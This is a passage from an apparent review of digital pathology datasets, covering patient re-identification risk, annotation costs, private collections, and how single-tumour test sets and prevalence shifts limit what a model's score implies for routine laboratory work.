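| Study | What the software had to match | Size of test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holub and colleagues | the same slide, scanned on different machines | 28 slides | almost always |
| Holub and colleagues | neighbouring sections | 151 pairs | almost always, with most encoders |
| Holub and colleagues | sections further apart in the same block | 80 patients | about 50% of patients |
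| Ganz and colleagues | other slides, mostly from the same tumour | 209 to 244 patients | 53% to 65% |
| Ganz and colleagues | slides from a later operation | 244 candidates, 39 with later operations | at most 13.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | other slides from the same TCGA case | about 320 patients | 14.0% and 20.3% |

All of these results are far better than guessing, which would succeed less than 0.5% of the time in Ganz and colleagues' tests. But the percentages are not directly comparable. Holub and colleagues counted a patient as exposed if the software correctly matched any one of that patient's anonymous slides. The patients in the 50% result had about seven slides each, which gave the attacker several chances. Zhang and colleagues' figures are lower partly because they used foundation models that nobody had trained to tell patients apart. Ganz and colleagues' success rate on the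 meningiomas also fell, to between 25% and 31%, when they used general-purpose encoders.

The software might have recognised how the laboratory prepared the slides rather than the tumour itself. Slides from one operation are often stained on the same day, and the dye changes as a batch progresses. Ganz and colleagues tried to stop the software from relying on these differences by randomly altering the colours during training. Their success rate was highest on the meningiomas, which all came from one hospital. Differences between hospitals therefore can't explain that result, but traces of a particular day's preparation still could.

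The results for later operations suggest that the software recognises a particular tumour, or the way staff prepared it, more than the patient. Operations on the same patient were 1,380 days apart on average, and a later tumour can look quite different from an earlier one. Ganz and colleagues conclude that their method is more likely to identify tumours than patients.

None of these methods can identify a patient from a slide alone. An attacker needs another slide, usually from the same tumour, that is already tied to the patient. The more realistic danger is that someone links two datasets. In an example from Holub and colleagues, a researcher receives coded patient records and slides from a hospital, then finds the same tumours in a public archive that also publishes genetic data. Combining the two lets the researcher learn more about each patient than the hospital agreed to share.

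This risk is greatest for rare tumours. Matching was almost certain to succeed when Holub and colleagues had fewer than five patients to choose from. They note that a specialised regional centre may see as few as five cases a year in some narrow disease categories. A rare diagnosis also narrows down who the patient could be. Holub and colleagues therefore recommend sharing such slides under contract, with safeguards, unless a hospital can show that the risk is low enough for open release. If hospitals follow this advice, open collections will continue to lack many rare tumours.

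Under European data protection law, data can count as anonymous even if some risk of identification remains. The test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify the person, given the cost, time and technology available. The same slide can therefore be anonymous in one setting and personal data in another, and each hospital has to judge this for itself. The hospital also needs a legal basis for anonymising the data.

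Ganz and colleagues suggest the stricter rule of including each patient in only one published dataset. That would prevent useful work such as the TUPAC16 contest, which reused TCGA slides.

### Expert labels

Pathologists' time limits how detailed a dataset's annotations can be. Only 209 of the 1,399 slides in the two CAMELYON collections have outlines of every metastasis, according to *Open Practices and Resources for Collaborative Digital Pathology* (Marée, 2019).

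Labelling single cells takes even more work. For MIDOG++, one pathologist searched every image twice, marking mitotic figures and objects that resembled them. Software then looked for any the pathologist had missed. A second pathologist classified each candidate without seeing the first label, and a third decided the cases on which they disagreed, about 20%. This process produced 26,288 labelled objects. The images cover only two square millimetres of each tumour, or about ten square centimetres of tissue in the whole dataset.

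The organisers of the 2025 contest also washed the H&E dyes off each slide used for their new images and restained it with an antibody that marks dividing cells. A pathologist could then blend the two images on screen. Even so, the first two pathologists reached a kappa of only 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### Commercial value and private collections

Slides are worth money, so their owners have a reason not to give them away. HistAI's commercial collection, for example, is much larger than its open one. In 2019, anyone could view more than 385,000 slides on a University of Leeds website, but they were not open data. Marée notes that they remained the university's property.

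Restrictions also affect slides that researchers can download. Marée found that some collections had no licence stating how they could be used. Asif and colleagues warn that limits on commercial use can keep a tool developed with the data from reaching hospitals.

Private collections are much larger than open ones. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes pathology foundation models as trained on millions of slides. Virchow, which the company Paige developed with slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering, was trained on about 1.5 million, more than eight times as many as the main open collections contain. Its successor, Virchow2, was trained on 3.1 million, about 17 times as many as those collections contain.

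Developers can reach this scale because they avoid two of the main obstacles. Pathologists do not have to annotate the slides used to train a foundation model. A hospital can also let a partner use its archive under contract without publishing any of it.

These huge collections are of little use for independent testing. A test needs reliable labels, and outsiders need to know which slides the model has already seen. Zhang and colleagues could trace patients through the public datasets used to teach models to answer questions, but not through the private collections used to train the encoders. They describe TCGA as the only public source that combines diagnostic-quality slides, free redistribution and matching reports. HISTAI now also has slides with text, but its origins and ethics approval remain undisclosed. Many developers therefore train and test on TCGA, even when they have a much larger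 private collection for training the encoder.

### Why one tumour type at a time?

So many datasets cover a single tumour type partly because researchers organise their work by disease, as in TCGA's separate cohorts and most recent additions to the Imaging Data Commons. The causes of scarcity make every dataset small, but they do not by themselves explain this focus on one tumour type.

The four main mitosis contests from 2012 to 2016 all used human breast cancer, as did the first MIDOG contest in 2021. MIDOG didn't extend the task to several tumour types until 2022. Staying with one cancer let each new team build on earlier labels and compare its results with those of earlier methods.

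Grading is another reason. A grading system turns what a pathologist sees into a measure of how aggressive a tumour is, and its rules usually apply to one tumour type. The Gleason grade, for example, has no meaning outside the prostate. Even systems that count the same thing use different thresholds. Aubreville and colleagues' 2023 paper gives these for mitotic figures in ten high-power microscope fields, an area of about two square millimetres:

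| Tumour | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human breast carcinoma | highest cut-off at 15 |
| Canine lung adenocarcinoma | highest grade above 30 |
| Canine lymphosarcoma | grade 2 above 60, grade 3 above 100 |

A count of 20 would exceed the highest cut-off for human breast cancer but would not reach grade 2 in canine lymphosarcoma. A dataset for grading both would need two sets of rules and probably two groups of specialists.

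Tumour types are easier to combine when the task is the same in all of them. Cells divide in every tumour, so the three MIDOG++ pathologists could apply one definition of a mitotic figure to all seven types. They still worked through the types one at a time. Aubreville and colleagues argue that a shared procedure makes results easier to compare than assembling several smaller datasets with different rules would.

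A limited number of labels also measures a model's performance more precisely on one tumour type than on each of many. Suppose a team labels 500 cancers and a model finds 90% of them. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the number of cancers. If all 500 are of one type, the margin is about 2.6 percentage points. If they are split equally among ten types, the margin for each type is about 8.3 points, because each has only 50 cancers. The team would then know roughly how the model performs on each type, but could easily miss a difference of a few points between types.

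Some tumours are rare, so it is hard to collect equal numbers of each type. Graz had 1,461 breast cases and 333 pancreas cases in 2023, and both counts include non-cancer cases. A team can collect enough breast cases for a dataset from one hospital in months, but a pancreatic dataset may take years or need several hospitals, each with its own approval.

A single tumour type can also be the better scientific choice. The first MIDOG contest focused on differences between scanners, and its breast cancers in MIDOG++ all come from Utrecht, with 50 from each of three scanners. If a model does worse on one scanner, neither the tumour type nor the hospital can be the reason, although chance differences between patients could be, because each scanner has a different set of 50 patients. If the organisers had used breast cancer on one scanner and melanoma on another, they could not have separated the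 scanner's effect from the tumour's.

A dataset of one tumour type is also enough for a product that handles only that type. A company that sells software only for prostate biopsies needs many prostate biopsies, including benign ones, and gains little from testing the software on melanoma.

### Efforts to open more slides

The Imaging Data Commons offers about 57,000 slides from TCGA, CPTAC and GTEx alone. It makes them much easier to find and use, but other projects collected most of its material, so it depends on those projects for new tumour types.

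Bigpicture brings in new slides, but researchers still have to apply for access. Its published totals count the slides in the repository, not the slides outsiders have received.

This arrangement resembles the contracts that Holub and colleagues recommend for riskier data, so it may be more realistic than open download for rare tumours. But two teams can compare their models on the same slides only if both get permission.

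Better catalogues could help with both approaches. Fiala and colleagues propose giving every slide a small map that records the organ, the kinds of tissue and any signs of disease. Staff could then search an archive for slides of normal lymph node, for example, without opening thousands of files. The team has built a working demonstration. Because AI produces the maps, a hospital would need to check them before using them to choose test cases.

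Contests can test models without releasing the slides. In the 2025 MIDOG contest, teams sent in their software and the organisers ran it on hidden images. Only three organisers had access to the test set and its labels. Eighteen teams each made one final submission to the mitosis detection track. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar system for other benchmarks, partly because developers cannot train on slides they never receive.

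When a test set is hidden, outside pathologists cannot check its labels, and developers can test a new model only while the organisers are accepting submissions. In the 2025 contest, the organisers accepted final submissions for three days.

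## How do the cases in public datasets differ from those a hospital laboratory sees?

Most specimens that reach a hospital laboratory contain no cancer, whereas most public tumour collections consist almost entirely of cancer cases. The evidence on laboratory caseloads comes mainly from studies that count pathologists' reports over several years. Their figures are only roughly comparable because the laboratories serve different hospitals and the studies classify diagnoses differently.

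### What laboratories receive

In *Update on pathology laboratory development and research in advancing regional cancer care*, Brownlee, Dewey and colleagues (2024) sorted the 32,793 adult specimens that the laboratory at Kamuzu Central Hospital in Lilongwe, Malawi, received between July 2011 and May 2019. Only 29% were malignant, and another 4% were premalignant, with changes that can turn into cancer. Non-malignant specimens made up 57%: reactive changes (27%), normal tissue (14%), benign lesions (12%) and infections (4%). The remaining 10% had no firm diagnosis. Cervical cancer, the most common cancer, accounted for only about 7% of all specimens.

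These proportions partly reflect the laboratory's support for a long-running lymphoma study. Lymphoma made up 7% of the laboratory's cancers, compared with an estimated 4% of cancers in Malawi as a whole.

Breast cancer has many public datasets, but it can be a small part of a laboratory's work. *Breast Cancer Pathology Turnaround Time in Botswana* (Martei, Narasimhamurthy and colleagues, 2017) reports that the National Health Laboratory in Gaborone examined about 6,500 biopsies and surgical specimens a year from nine hospitals, and that less than 5% of them were malignant breast cancer. At a private laboratory in Botswana, with 1,400 specimens a year, the share was about 4%.

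A Chinese telepathology service, in which hospitals send scanned slides to specialists elsewhere, provides similar counts. He, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a Cloud-Based Telepathology System in China*, analysed 23,167 cases that 83 hospitals submitted between 2016 and 2019. The specialists confirmed 52.2% as benign, 22.5% as malignant and 0.8% as borderline. Another 20.6% needed further examination, usually antibody stains, and the specialists could not diagnose the other 3.9%. Malignant cases outnumbered benign ones in only four of the 26 body sites, including the oesophagus and lung.

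Unlike a typical laboratory, a consultation service receives cases that someone has already chosen to send. About 88% of the Chinese cases came from county-level hospitals, which have few senior pathologists. Local pathologists had little reason to submit easy cases, so the share of unresolved cases is probably higher than in ordinary work. The mix of organs may also be unusual. Bone and soft tissue supplied 12.5% of cases, compared with 6.4% for breast and 1.8% for skin.

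Consultations are a small part of the work at an ordinary regional laboratory. The laboratory in Hamilton, Ontario, which serves four hospitals, received about 3,500 outside consultations a year, compared with about 64,000 cases of its own. Bonert, Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *Evolution of anatomic pathology workload from 2011 to 2019*, analysed 574,093 reports on the laboratory's own cases and found that about 71% were surgical. Most of the rest were cytology (the study of loose cells, as in a cervical smear), which a dataset of tissue sections leaves out.

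The Ontario study's fee figures suggest about 20 biopsy cases for every large resection, though the study does not separate benign from malignant cases. Bonert and colleagues calculated what each class of case would earn in a year under the province's fee schedule. The class that covers most biopsies came to 4.8 million Canadian dollars, with a median fee of $97, and large resections came to 0.87 million, with a median fee of $347. Dividing each total by its median fee gives the number of cases only approximately, since the median can differ from the average.

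A laboratory's case mix also changes over time. During the nine years of the Ontario study, small gynaecological specimens moved to another laboratory. The mix can also change within weeks. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on diagnostic pathology in the Netherlands* (van Velthuysen, van Eeden and colleagues, 2022) found that in four weeks of the first lockdown, pathologists received only 33% of the specimens they would normally expect. For most tissues, benign diagnoses fell more than malignant ones, and biopsies fell more than resections. A dataset from those weeks would therefore contain a larger share of cancers than one from the same hospitals a year earlier.

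### The long tail of diagnoses

In many kinds of specimen, a few findings account for most cases and a large number of rare ones share the rest. Statisticians call this pattern a long tail. Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, documented it in stomach and colon biopsies from the Charité, a university hospital in Berlin. The ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 other diseases shared the remaining 10%. The team's 1,112 colon slides had the following diagnoses:

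| Diagnosis | Slides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tissue | 507 | 45.6% |
| Low-grade adenoma (a precancerous polyp) | 321 | 28.9% |
| Hyperplastic polyp (usually harmless) | 139 | 12.5% |
| Sessile serrated lesion (a flat polyp that can become cancer) | 45 | 4.0% |
| Colorectal adenocarcinoma (the usual bowel cancer) | 23 | 2.1% |
| 21 other diagnoses | 77 | 6.9% |

The true share of rare findings may be below 10%. Of the 200 stomach and colon slides with rare findings, 74 came from archives going back to 2000, while those with common findings all came from 2020 and 2021. Without the archive slides, rare findings would make up about 6% of the total.

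Even with that extra material, many diseases had hardly any examples. The stomach slides included 33 rare diagnoses, 17 of them with only one slide each. These included a parasitic worm and cancers that had spread from the lung, pancreas and urinary tract. One slide cannot show how often a model would recognise a disease. Dippel and colleagues argue that most research avoids this problem by reporting high performance only on selected sets of common findings.

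The duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, shows a similar pattern. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* (2025) counted 6,245 duodenal biopsies over 18 months. About 74% were normal and 5.5% showed active coeliac disease, while some categories had fewer than ten biopsies. According to the audit, automated diagnosis is unlikely to be safe for these small categories, and certain key words on doctors' request forms point to them.

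Botta, Gatta and colleagues (2020) found in *Incidence and survival of rare cancers in the US and Europe* that rare cancers together account for 20% to 24% of cancer patients in Europe and the US. European researchers define a cancer as rare if fewer than six people per 100,000 develop it each year. Using diagnoses from 2000 to 2007, Botta, Gatta and colleagues identified 196 cancers that were rare in both places. In the US, all the rare cancers together had 114 new cases per 100,000 people a year, so the average one had about six new cases a year per million people. A hospital serving a million people would need more than 15 years to collect 100 patients with the average rare cancer.

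A cancer can also be rare in one place and common in another. Thyroid carcinoma was rare in Europe but common in the US, while invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer, was common in Europe but rare in the US. The number of rare cancers depends on how finely researchers divide them. *A single centre experience of patients with rare cancers* (2025) describes three levels: medullary carcinoma belongs to the endocrine carcinomas of the thyroid, which belong to the neuroendocrine tumours. A dataset could therefore cover a broad group while missing most of the diagnoses in it.

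### A laboratory beside a dataset

TCGA's breast cohort, the most widely used public set of breast slides, has almost no benign disease. When a Japanese team collected 100 TCGA slides for *Breast Invasive Ductal Carcinoma Classification on Whole Slide Images* (2021), only four benign cases were available. The contrast with the Malawian laboratory is large:

| | Kamuzu Central Hospital | 100 TCGA breast slides |
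|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 29% | 96% |
| Premalignant | 4% | none |
| Benign, reactive, infectious or normal | 57% | 4% |
| No firm diagnosis | 10% | none |
| Cytology | 23% | none |
| Organs | many | breast only |

The gap is just as wide within a single organ. Adenocarcinoma appeared on 2.1% of the Berlin colon slides, whereas every patient in SurGen, the British collection, had colorectal cancer. *Artificial intelligence-based triage of large bowel biopsies can improve workflow* (Mayall, Goodhead and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 5% of large bowel biopsies in the UK come from growths that are obviously cancer when the doctor takes the sample, and that about 60% show nothing abnormal. HISTAI, with 55% benign cases, is much closer to a laboratory's mix than the cancer collections.

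### How selection changes the cases

A dataset's creators usually begin by choosing one diagnosis, which excludes more cases than any later step. A team that searches an archive for melanoma leaves out every other tumour, along with most of the moles and inflamed skin that a pathologist has to distinguish from it. If the team wants comparison cases, it has to decide how many to add. *Deep Learning Approach to Classify Cutaneous Melanoma in a Whole Slide Image* (2023) began with 751 skin specimens from Japanese hospitals, of which 97 (13%) were melanoma. The researchers kept 78 melanomas and picked 88 of the 654 other specimens to give roughly equal groups, which raised melanoma's share to 47%.

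The 19 missing melanomas show the effect of keeping only clear cases. The team excluded them, a fifth of the melanomas, because of "diagnostic inconsistency". They were probably among the hardest to recognise. Fourteen were melanoma in situ, an early form that has not grown beyond the outer layer of the skin. A dataset that requires a definite label would also lose the 10% of Malawian specimens and the 24% of Chinese cases that had no firm diagnosis.

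A dataset of resections instead of biopsies leaves out small samples, in which the only tumour may be a few cells at the edge. It also leaves out many of the patients whose biopsy showed that they did not need an operation. *Assessment of deep learning assistance for the pathological diagnosis of gastric cancer* (2022) used only biopsies, because pathologists often take a surgical specimen as a sign that the tumour is malignant. Its test set had 60 benign and 50 malignant cases, which the paper describes as representing essentially all the stomach specimens in daily work. The set may represent the kinds of lesion seen in daily work, but probably not their proportions. Malignant cases made up 45% of the test set and only about 6% of the Berlin stomach slides. Stomach cancer is more common in China than in Germany, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

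Researchers also tend to discard poor slides, which removes folded tissue, air bubbles, blurred areas and other faults that a model would encounter in use. Mayall and colleagues, who work in a British general hospital, found some fault or extraneous feature on most of their slides, most often the edge of the glass cover or printing. They kept these slides and trained their model to recognise such features as a separate category. The Japanese breast cancer team excluded badly scanned cases before it began. Before testing their Berlin model on slides from Munich, Dippel and colleagues left out those with tears unlike any in the Berlin slides. Some slides are too poor even for pathologists, who could not diagnose 2.3% of the Chinese cases because of slide quality.

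For tasks such as counting dividing cells, public datasets often include only a small region of each slide, chosen by a pathologist, such as the two square millimetres per tumour in MIDOG++. The rest of the slide may contain normal tissue, dead tissue and inflammation, where a model can produce false positives that are left out of the test results.

Some datasets include only one slide per patient, such as the Chinese stomach study's 110 slides from 110 cases. In practice, one examination of the large bowel typically produces between one and five specimens, and sometimes more than ten. Each specimen can yield several slides, and the pathologist reads them all before writing one report. A dataset with one slide per patient leaves out the rest, including those without tumour. This makes the test cases independent, but they cannot show how often a model would raise at least one false alarm across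 a patient's whole set of slides.

Even a study designed around rare diseases may have to include a higher proportion of them than a laboratory normally sees. Rare findings made up 9% of Dippel and colleagues' colon slides from Berlin but 60% of those from Munich (94 of 157). Without such enrichment, at the Berlin rate, a team would need about 4,800 colon slides to find 100 adenocarcinomas. The Japanese breast cancer team instead chose its hospital test cases at random, to keep the proportions as close to clinical practice as possible. However, it drew them only from invasive ductal carcinomas and benign lesions, so the proportions were realistic for those two categories but the test included no other breast cancers.

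## What does a score on one tumour type logically imply about other cases?

A model's overall accuracy in a laboratory is an average of its accuracy on each type of case, weighted by how common that type is. If pₖ is the share of cases that belong to type k, and aₖ is the model's accuracy on that type, then overall accuracy is

A = Σₖ pₖaₖ

Every case has to belong to exactly one type, so the list includes normal tissue, inflammation and benign lesions as well as tumours. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) uses a more general form of this sum, called expected cost, which lets some errors count more than others. If every error counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, expected cost is 1 minus accuracy.

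A test on a single tumour type measures the model's accuracy on that type and leaves its accuracy on the others unknown. Suppose the tested type makes up 30% of a laboratory's cases and the model is right on 95% of them. These cases contribute 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285 to overall accuracy. The other 70% can contribute anything from 0, if the model gets them all wrong, to 0.70, if it gets them all right. Without further assumptions, overall accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 0.285 to 0.985.

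That range is 0.70 wide because 70% of cases are untested. Testing more slides of the same tumour type would make the 0.95 more precise but would not narrow the range. The range is even wider if the tested type is less common. Malignant breast cancer made up less than 5% of specimens at the national laboratory in Gaborone. Even at 5%, an accuracy of 0.95 on breast cancer would leave overall accuracy anywhere between about 0.05 and almost 1.

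The lower limit assumes that the model is wrong on every untested case, which nobody expects. But any narrower range depends on another assumption about those cases. In the 30% example, assuming that the model is right on at least half of the rest would raise the lower limit to 0.635. Even this assumption can be too generous, because models make systematic errors. A model that mistakes inflammation for cancer could be wrong on nearly every inflamed biopsy.

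### Reweighting a score

If a team has measured performance on every type separately, it can predict the overall score for a different case mix. The same sum works for sensitivity, with shares of cancers instead of shares of all cases. In this invented example, the test set contains mostly the easiest cancer:

| | Sensitivity | Share of cancers in test set | Share of cancers in laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
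| Cancer A | 0.95 | 80% | 30% |
| Cancer B | 0.80 | 15% | 40% |
| Cancer C | 0.60 | 5% | 30% |
| Overall sensitivity | | 0.91 | 0.785 |

The same model misses 9 of every 100 cancers in the test set and 21.5 of every 100 in the laboratory.

This calculation assumes that the test included every type of cancer the laboratory receives, and that the team knows the laboratory's proportions. It also assumes that the model is as sensitive to each type in the laboratory as it was in the test, which is harder to establish. The choice of cases affects this, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. If a dataset's creators select cases only by diagnosis, the images within each diagnosis remain representative and reweighting can correct the proportions, but the correction is much harder if they also reject images for their appearance, such as those that look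 ambiguous.

Godau and colleagues tested reweighting on 30 medical image tasks, ranging from X-rays to microscopy. They measured each model on a test set with equal numbers in each class, then on sets where the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. Without any adjustment to the models, accuracy changed by as much as 0.18 and the F1 score by as much as 0.46. Expected cost, reweighted for the new proportions, remained a reliable estimate. But the team created the new sets by resampling the original datasets, so the images within each class stayed the same. Those images may differ at another hospital, and Godau and colleagues still consider a test on the new site's own data indispensable.

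A model's performance can also vary within a single tumour type. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, warn that a model with good average accuracy can do more than 20% worse on some subsets of cases, a problem known as hidden stratification. If cancer B in the example has an easy and a difficult subtype, the model's sensitivity of 0.80 applies only to one mixture of the two.

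### Prevalence and false alarms

The share of cases with cancer, or prevalence, has an especially large effect on positive predictive value, the share of a model's flags that are right. With prevalence π,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Here are the results for 2,000 cases if sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95:

| | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
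|---|---|---|
| Cancers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cancers flagged | 950 | 95 |
| Other cases flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At 5% prevalence, half of the flags are false alarms. Accuracy does not show this, and a program that called every case benign would also be 95% accurate. At 2.1% prevalence, the share of adenocarcinoma among the Berlin colon slides, positive predictive value would fall from 0.50 to 0.29. A test set with equal numbers of cancers and benign cases therefore makes a model's flags look far more trustworthy than they would be in a typical laboratory.

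A contest on endoscopy images shows how hard it is to avoid false alarms when disease is rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 11 teams that built software to find early cancerous changes in the oesophagus. About 12% of the test images showed such changes, so the organisers repeatedly drew samples with 100 normal images for each abnormal one, to match routine surveillance. Several methods ranked the images well, but most had low positive predictive value. With 100 normal images for each abnormal one, software with a sensitivity of 0.90 would need a specificity of about 0.991 for half of its flags to be right.

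### Four kinds of change

Proportions are only one of the things that can change between a test and a laboratory. The images can look different, the cases can be harder, and some can have a diagnosis that the model was never built to give. Castro and colleagues have names for several of these changes:

| What changes | Example | Castro and colleagues' closest term | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
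| Proportions | More benign biopsies | Prevalence shift | Reweighting |
| Appearance | A new scanner or stain | Acquisition shift | Adjusting the images or the model |
| Difficulty | More early or sparse disease | Manifestation shift | New test cases that include it |
| Possible diagnoses | A metastasis in a model for primary tumours | None | A new output, or a way to abstain |

Several of these changes can happen at once, and a laboratory may struggle to tell them apart. If a model starts flagging 15% of cases instead of 10%, there may be more cancers, or a new scanner may have raised the model's scores. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that these two changes can have similar effects on a model's outputs. Corrections for prevalence assume that nothing else has changed, so using one after a scanner change could make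 the results worse.

According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a pretrained model can often work on images from a new scanner because the basic structure of the images and the link between image and diagnosis stay the same. A new tumour type can change that link. For example, glands are normal in the colon, but in a lymph node they usually mean that a cancer has spread. A model that learned to interpret glands in one organ could be wrong in the other, even if the slides came from the same laboratory and scanner.

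### The spectrum effect

Diagnostic tests make most of their mistakes on borderline cases. Sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the diseased cases are mild or unclear, and specificity on how many of the cases without the disease resemble it. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) calls this the spectrum effect and traces the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein.

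A simulation compared a test's accuracy in two populations, each with disease in 20% of people. In one population, many people were close to the cut-off between healthy and ill, and the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, the healthy and the ill formed two well-separated groups, and sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. A study can create that separation by comparing obviously ill hospital patients with healthy volunteers. A slide dataset can do the same by leaving out cases on which pathologists disagree.

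Correcting for prevalence does not solve this problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a doctor who wants to use a new test for bacterial infection in a clinic where 10% of patients with relevant symptoms have such an infection. A study of clear-cut cases reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. At the clinic's prevalence, this implies that 78% of positive results would be right. A study of the general population finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which implies that only 50% would be right at the same prevalence.

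The effect also occurs in real pathology. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) compared how well pathologists detected the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in biopsies from Portugal and Mozambique. A DNA test established which patients were infected, and the same experienced pathologists examined both sets of biopsies. They found the bacterium in 96.2% of infected Portuguese patients (100 of 104) but only 66.3% of infected Mozambicans (63 of 95). Infection was very common in both groups (98.1% and 93.1%), so prevalence cannot explain the gap.

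The likely reason is that the Mozambican patients had fewer bacteria. Of the infections that the pathologists did find, 20.6% were mild in Mozambique, compared with 5.0% in Portugal. Laboratories in the two countries prepared the DNA differently, but Lunet and colleagues argue that the true gap would be larger if the Mozambican DNA test missed infections.

Some variation of this kind occurs in ordinary use and does not mean a study was flawed. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, found that the sensitivity or specificity of cervical smears varied with a woman's age, her human papillomavirus test result, and the study setting. They use "spectrum bias" only when such variation also changes how likely disease is after a given result.

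### When the right diagnosis is not an option

Two common kinds of lung cancer are adenocarcinoma, which often forms glands, and squamous cell carcinoma, whose cells resemble those in the surface layer of skin. Many research models choose between these two or similar categories. *Using a convolutional neural network for classification* describes a model trained on 132 slides, half squamous and half non-squamous, all from tumours that began in the lung. But cancers of the bowel, breast and kidney often spread to the lung, so laboratories also receive lung biopsies that contain metastases.

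Suppose a laboratory gives a model with two lung cancer classes a biopsy of bowel cancer that has spread to the lung. The model computes a raw score for each class and typically converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so raw scores of 8 and 5 give the higher-scoring class a probability of 95%, as do scores of −5 and −8. The model can therefore report adenocarcinoma with 95% probability even if the slide is a poor match for both classes. That answer would be right about the broad kind of cancer but wrong about where it began, which matters for treatment.

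*Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* (Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues, 2022) tested a possible safeguard on a model that distinguished the same two lung cancers. The model analysed each patch 30 times with different parts of the network switched off at random, and the software marked a slide as low-confidence if the answers varied too much. The team then ran it on 4,015 slides of tumours from other organs that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma, so neither possible answer could be right. The software marked 78.5% of the slides as low-confidence but gave a wrong diagnosis with high confidence for the other 862. These tumours were only stand-ins for metastases, which would have lung tissue around them and might look more like the slides the model was trained on.

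Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag unfamiliar cases directly. Asif and colleagues explain that for a model trained only on colorectal biopsies, tissue from any other organ would be out of distribution. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares each slide with an example slide and a written description of each known class, and flags the slide if no class is a close match.

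They tested the detector as a safeguard for the same choice between two lung cancers. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the two lung cancers, it also accepted between 6% and 27% of adenocarcinomas from the breast, colon or pancreas, depending on the dataset. It distinguished the two lung cancers from benign lung conditions that resemble cancer with an AUC of 0.97, but from rarer lung cancers with an AUC of 0.87. The benign slides came from GTEx and the two lung cancers from TCGA, so differences in slide preparation may have made the benign cases easier to distinguish.

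Another solution is to add outputs for more diagnoses. *Deep learning-based six-type classifier for lung cancer and mimics* describes a model that can identify several lung cancers and conditions that resemble them. This helps with the diagnoses its developers included, but the model still needs a way to abstain when an image shows any other condition.

### The argument for transfer

There are good reasons to expect a model to have some success on new tumour types. This assumes that tumours share visible features, that the model relies on those features, and that nothing in the new type imitates or hides them. The model can fail if any of these assumptions is wrong.

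Many tumours share features, such as enlarged, dark nuclei and disorderly growth. Kahya and colleagues say adenocarcinomas from different organs look almost identical. Dolezal and colleagues ran their lung model, without the confidence filter, on cancers from elsewhere in the body. It correctly identified 98.6% of 700 squamous cell carcinomas and 76.3% of 2,456 adenocarcinomas. The squamous cancers came from only three parts of the body and the adenocarcinomas from 11, which may explain some of the difference. These results are evidence of transfer, but every slide came from a cancer case, so the test could not show whether the model would mistake benign tissue for cancer.

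Some cancers lack the usual features of malignancy. The cells of a follicular thyroid carcinoma can look much like those of a benign thyroid nodule, so pathologists recognise the cancer by finding where it has grown through its capsule or into blood vessels. A model that had learned to identify cancer by abnormal nuclei could miss it.

It is also hard to know which features a model uses. Homeyer and colleagues warn of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that happens to accompany the diagnosis, such as the scanner or the patient's age. One check is to remove the tumour from the images and train a simple model on what remains. If that model still does better than chance, the dataset contains other clues to the diagnosis.

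A model can also learn a medically sound rule that works only in one setting. Normal lymph nodes contain almost no epithelial cells, the kind that line organs and form glands, so a model could find breast cancer in the CAMELYON lymph nodes by detecting any epithelial tissue. The same rule would miss lymphoma, which arises from the kind of cells normally found in lymph nodes, and would raise false alarms in the breast, where normal ducts are epithelial. A high score on CAMELYON does not show whether a model has learned this rule or a more general ability to recognise cancer.

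Non-cancerous tissue may look like cancer or hide it. Healing tissue and active but healthy lymph nodes can have enlarged nuclei and many dividing cells. Some stomach cancers spread as single cells that are easy to overlook in inflamed tissue. These problems vary by organ. In the Brazilian prostate study, for example, gland atrophy caused false alarms. Researchers can use slides of the original tumour type to investigate what a model has learned, but they need slides from the new organ to find out what will cause errors there.

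Even if all three parts of the argument hold, the original threshold may not suit a tumour type whose nuclei are only slightly abnormal, just as it may not suit a new scanner.

The argument is strong enough to justify trying a model on new tumour types, and researchers have done so for mitosis detection and whole-slide diagnosis.

### The defence of narrow tests

A company that sells software for one tumour type does not need to show that the software works on others. Homeyer and colleagues recommend that developers define the intended use, then test on a representative sample of all the images the software could be given in that use. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* similarly states that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group.

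A laboratory usually cannot choose cases by tumour type, because the pathologist is still trying to find out the type. Staff can send every breast biopsy to a breast cancer detector, but these will include inflammation, lymphomas, metastases from other organs and benign lesions that resemble cancer, as well as breast cancers.

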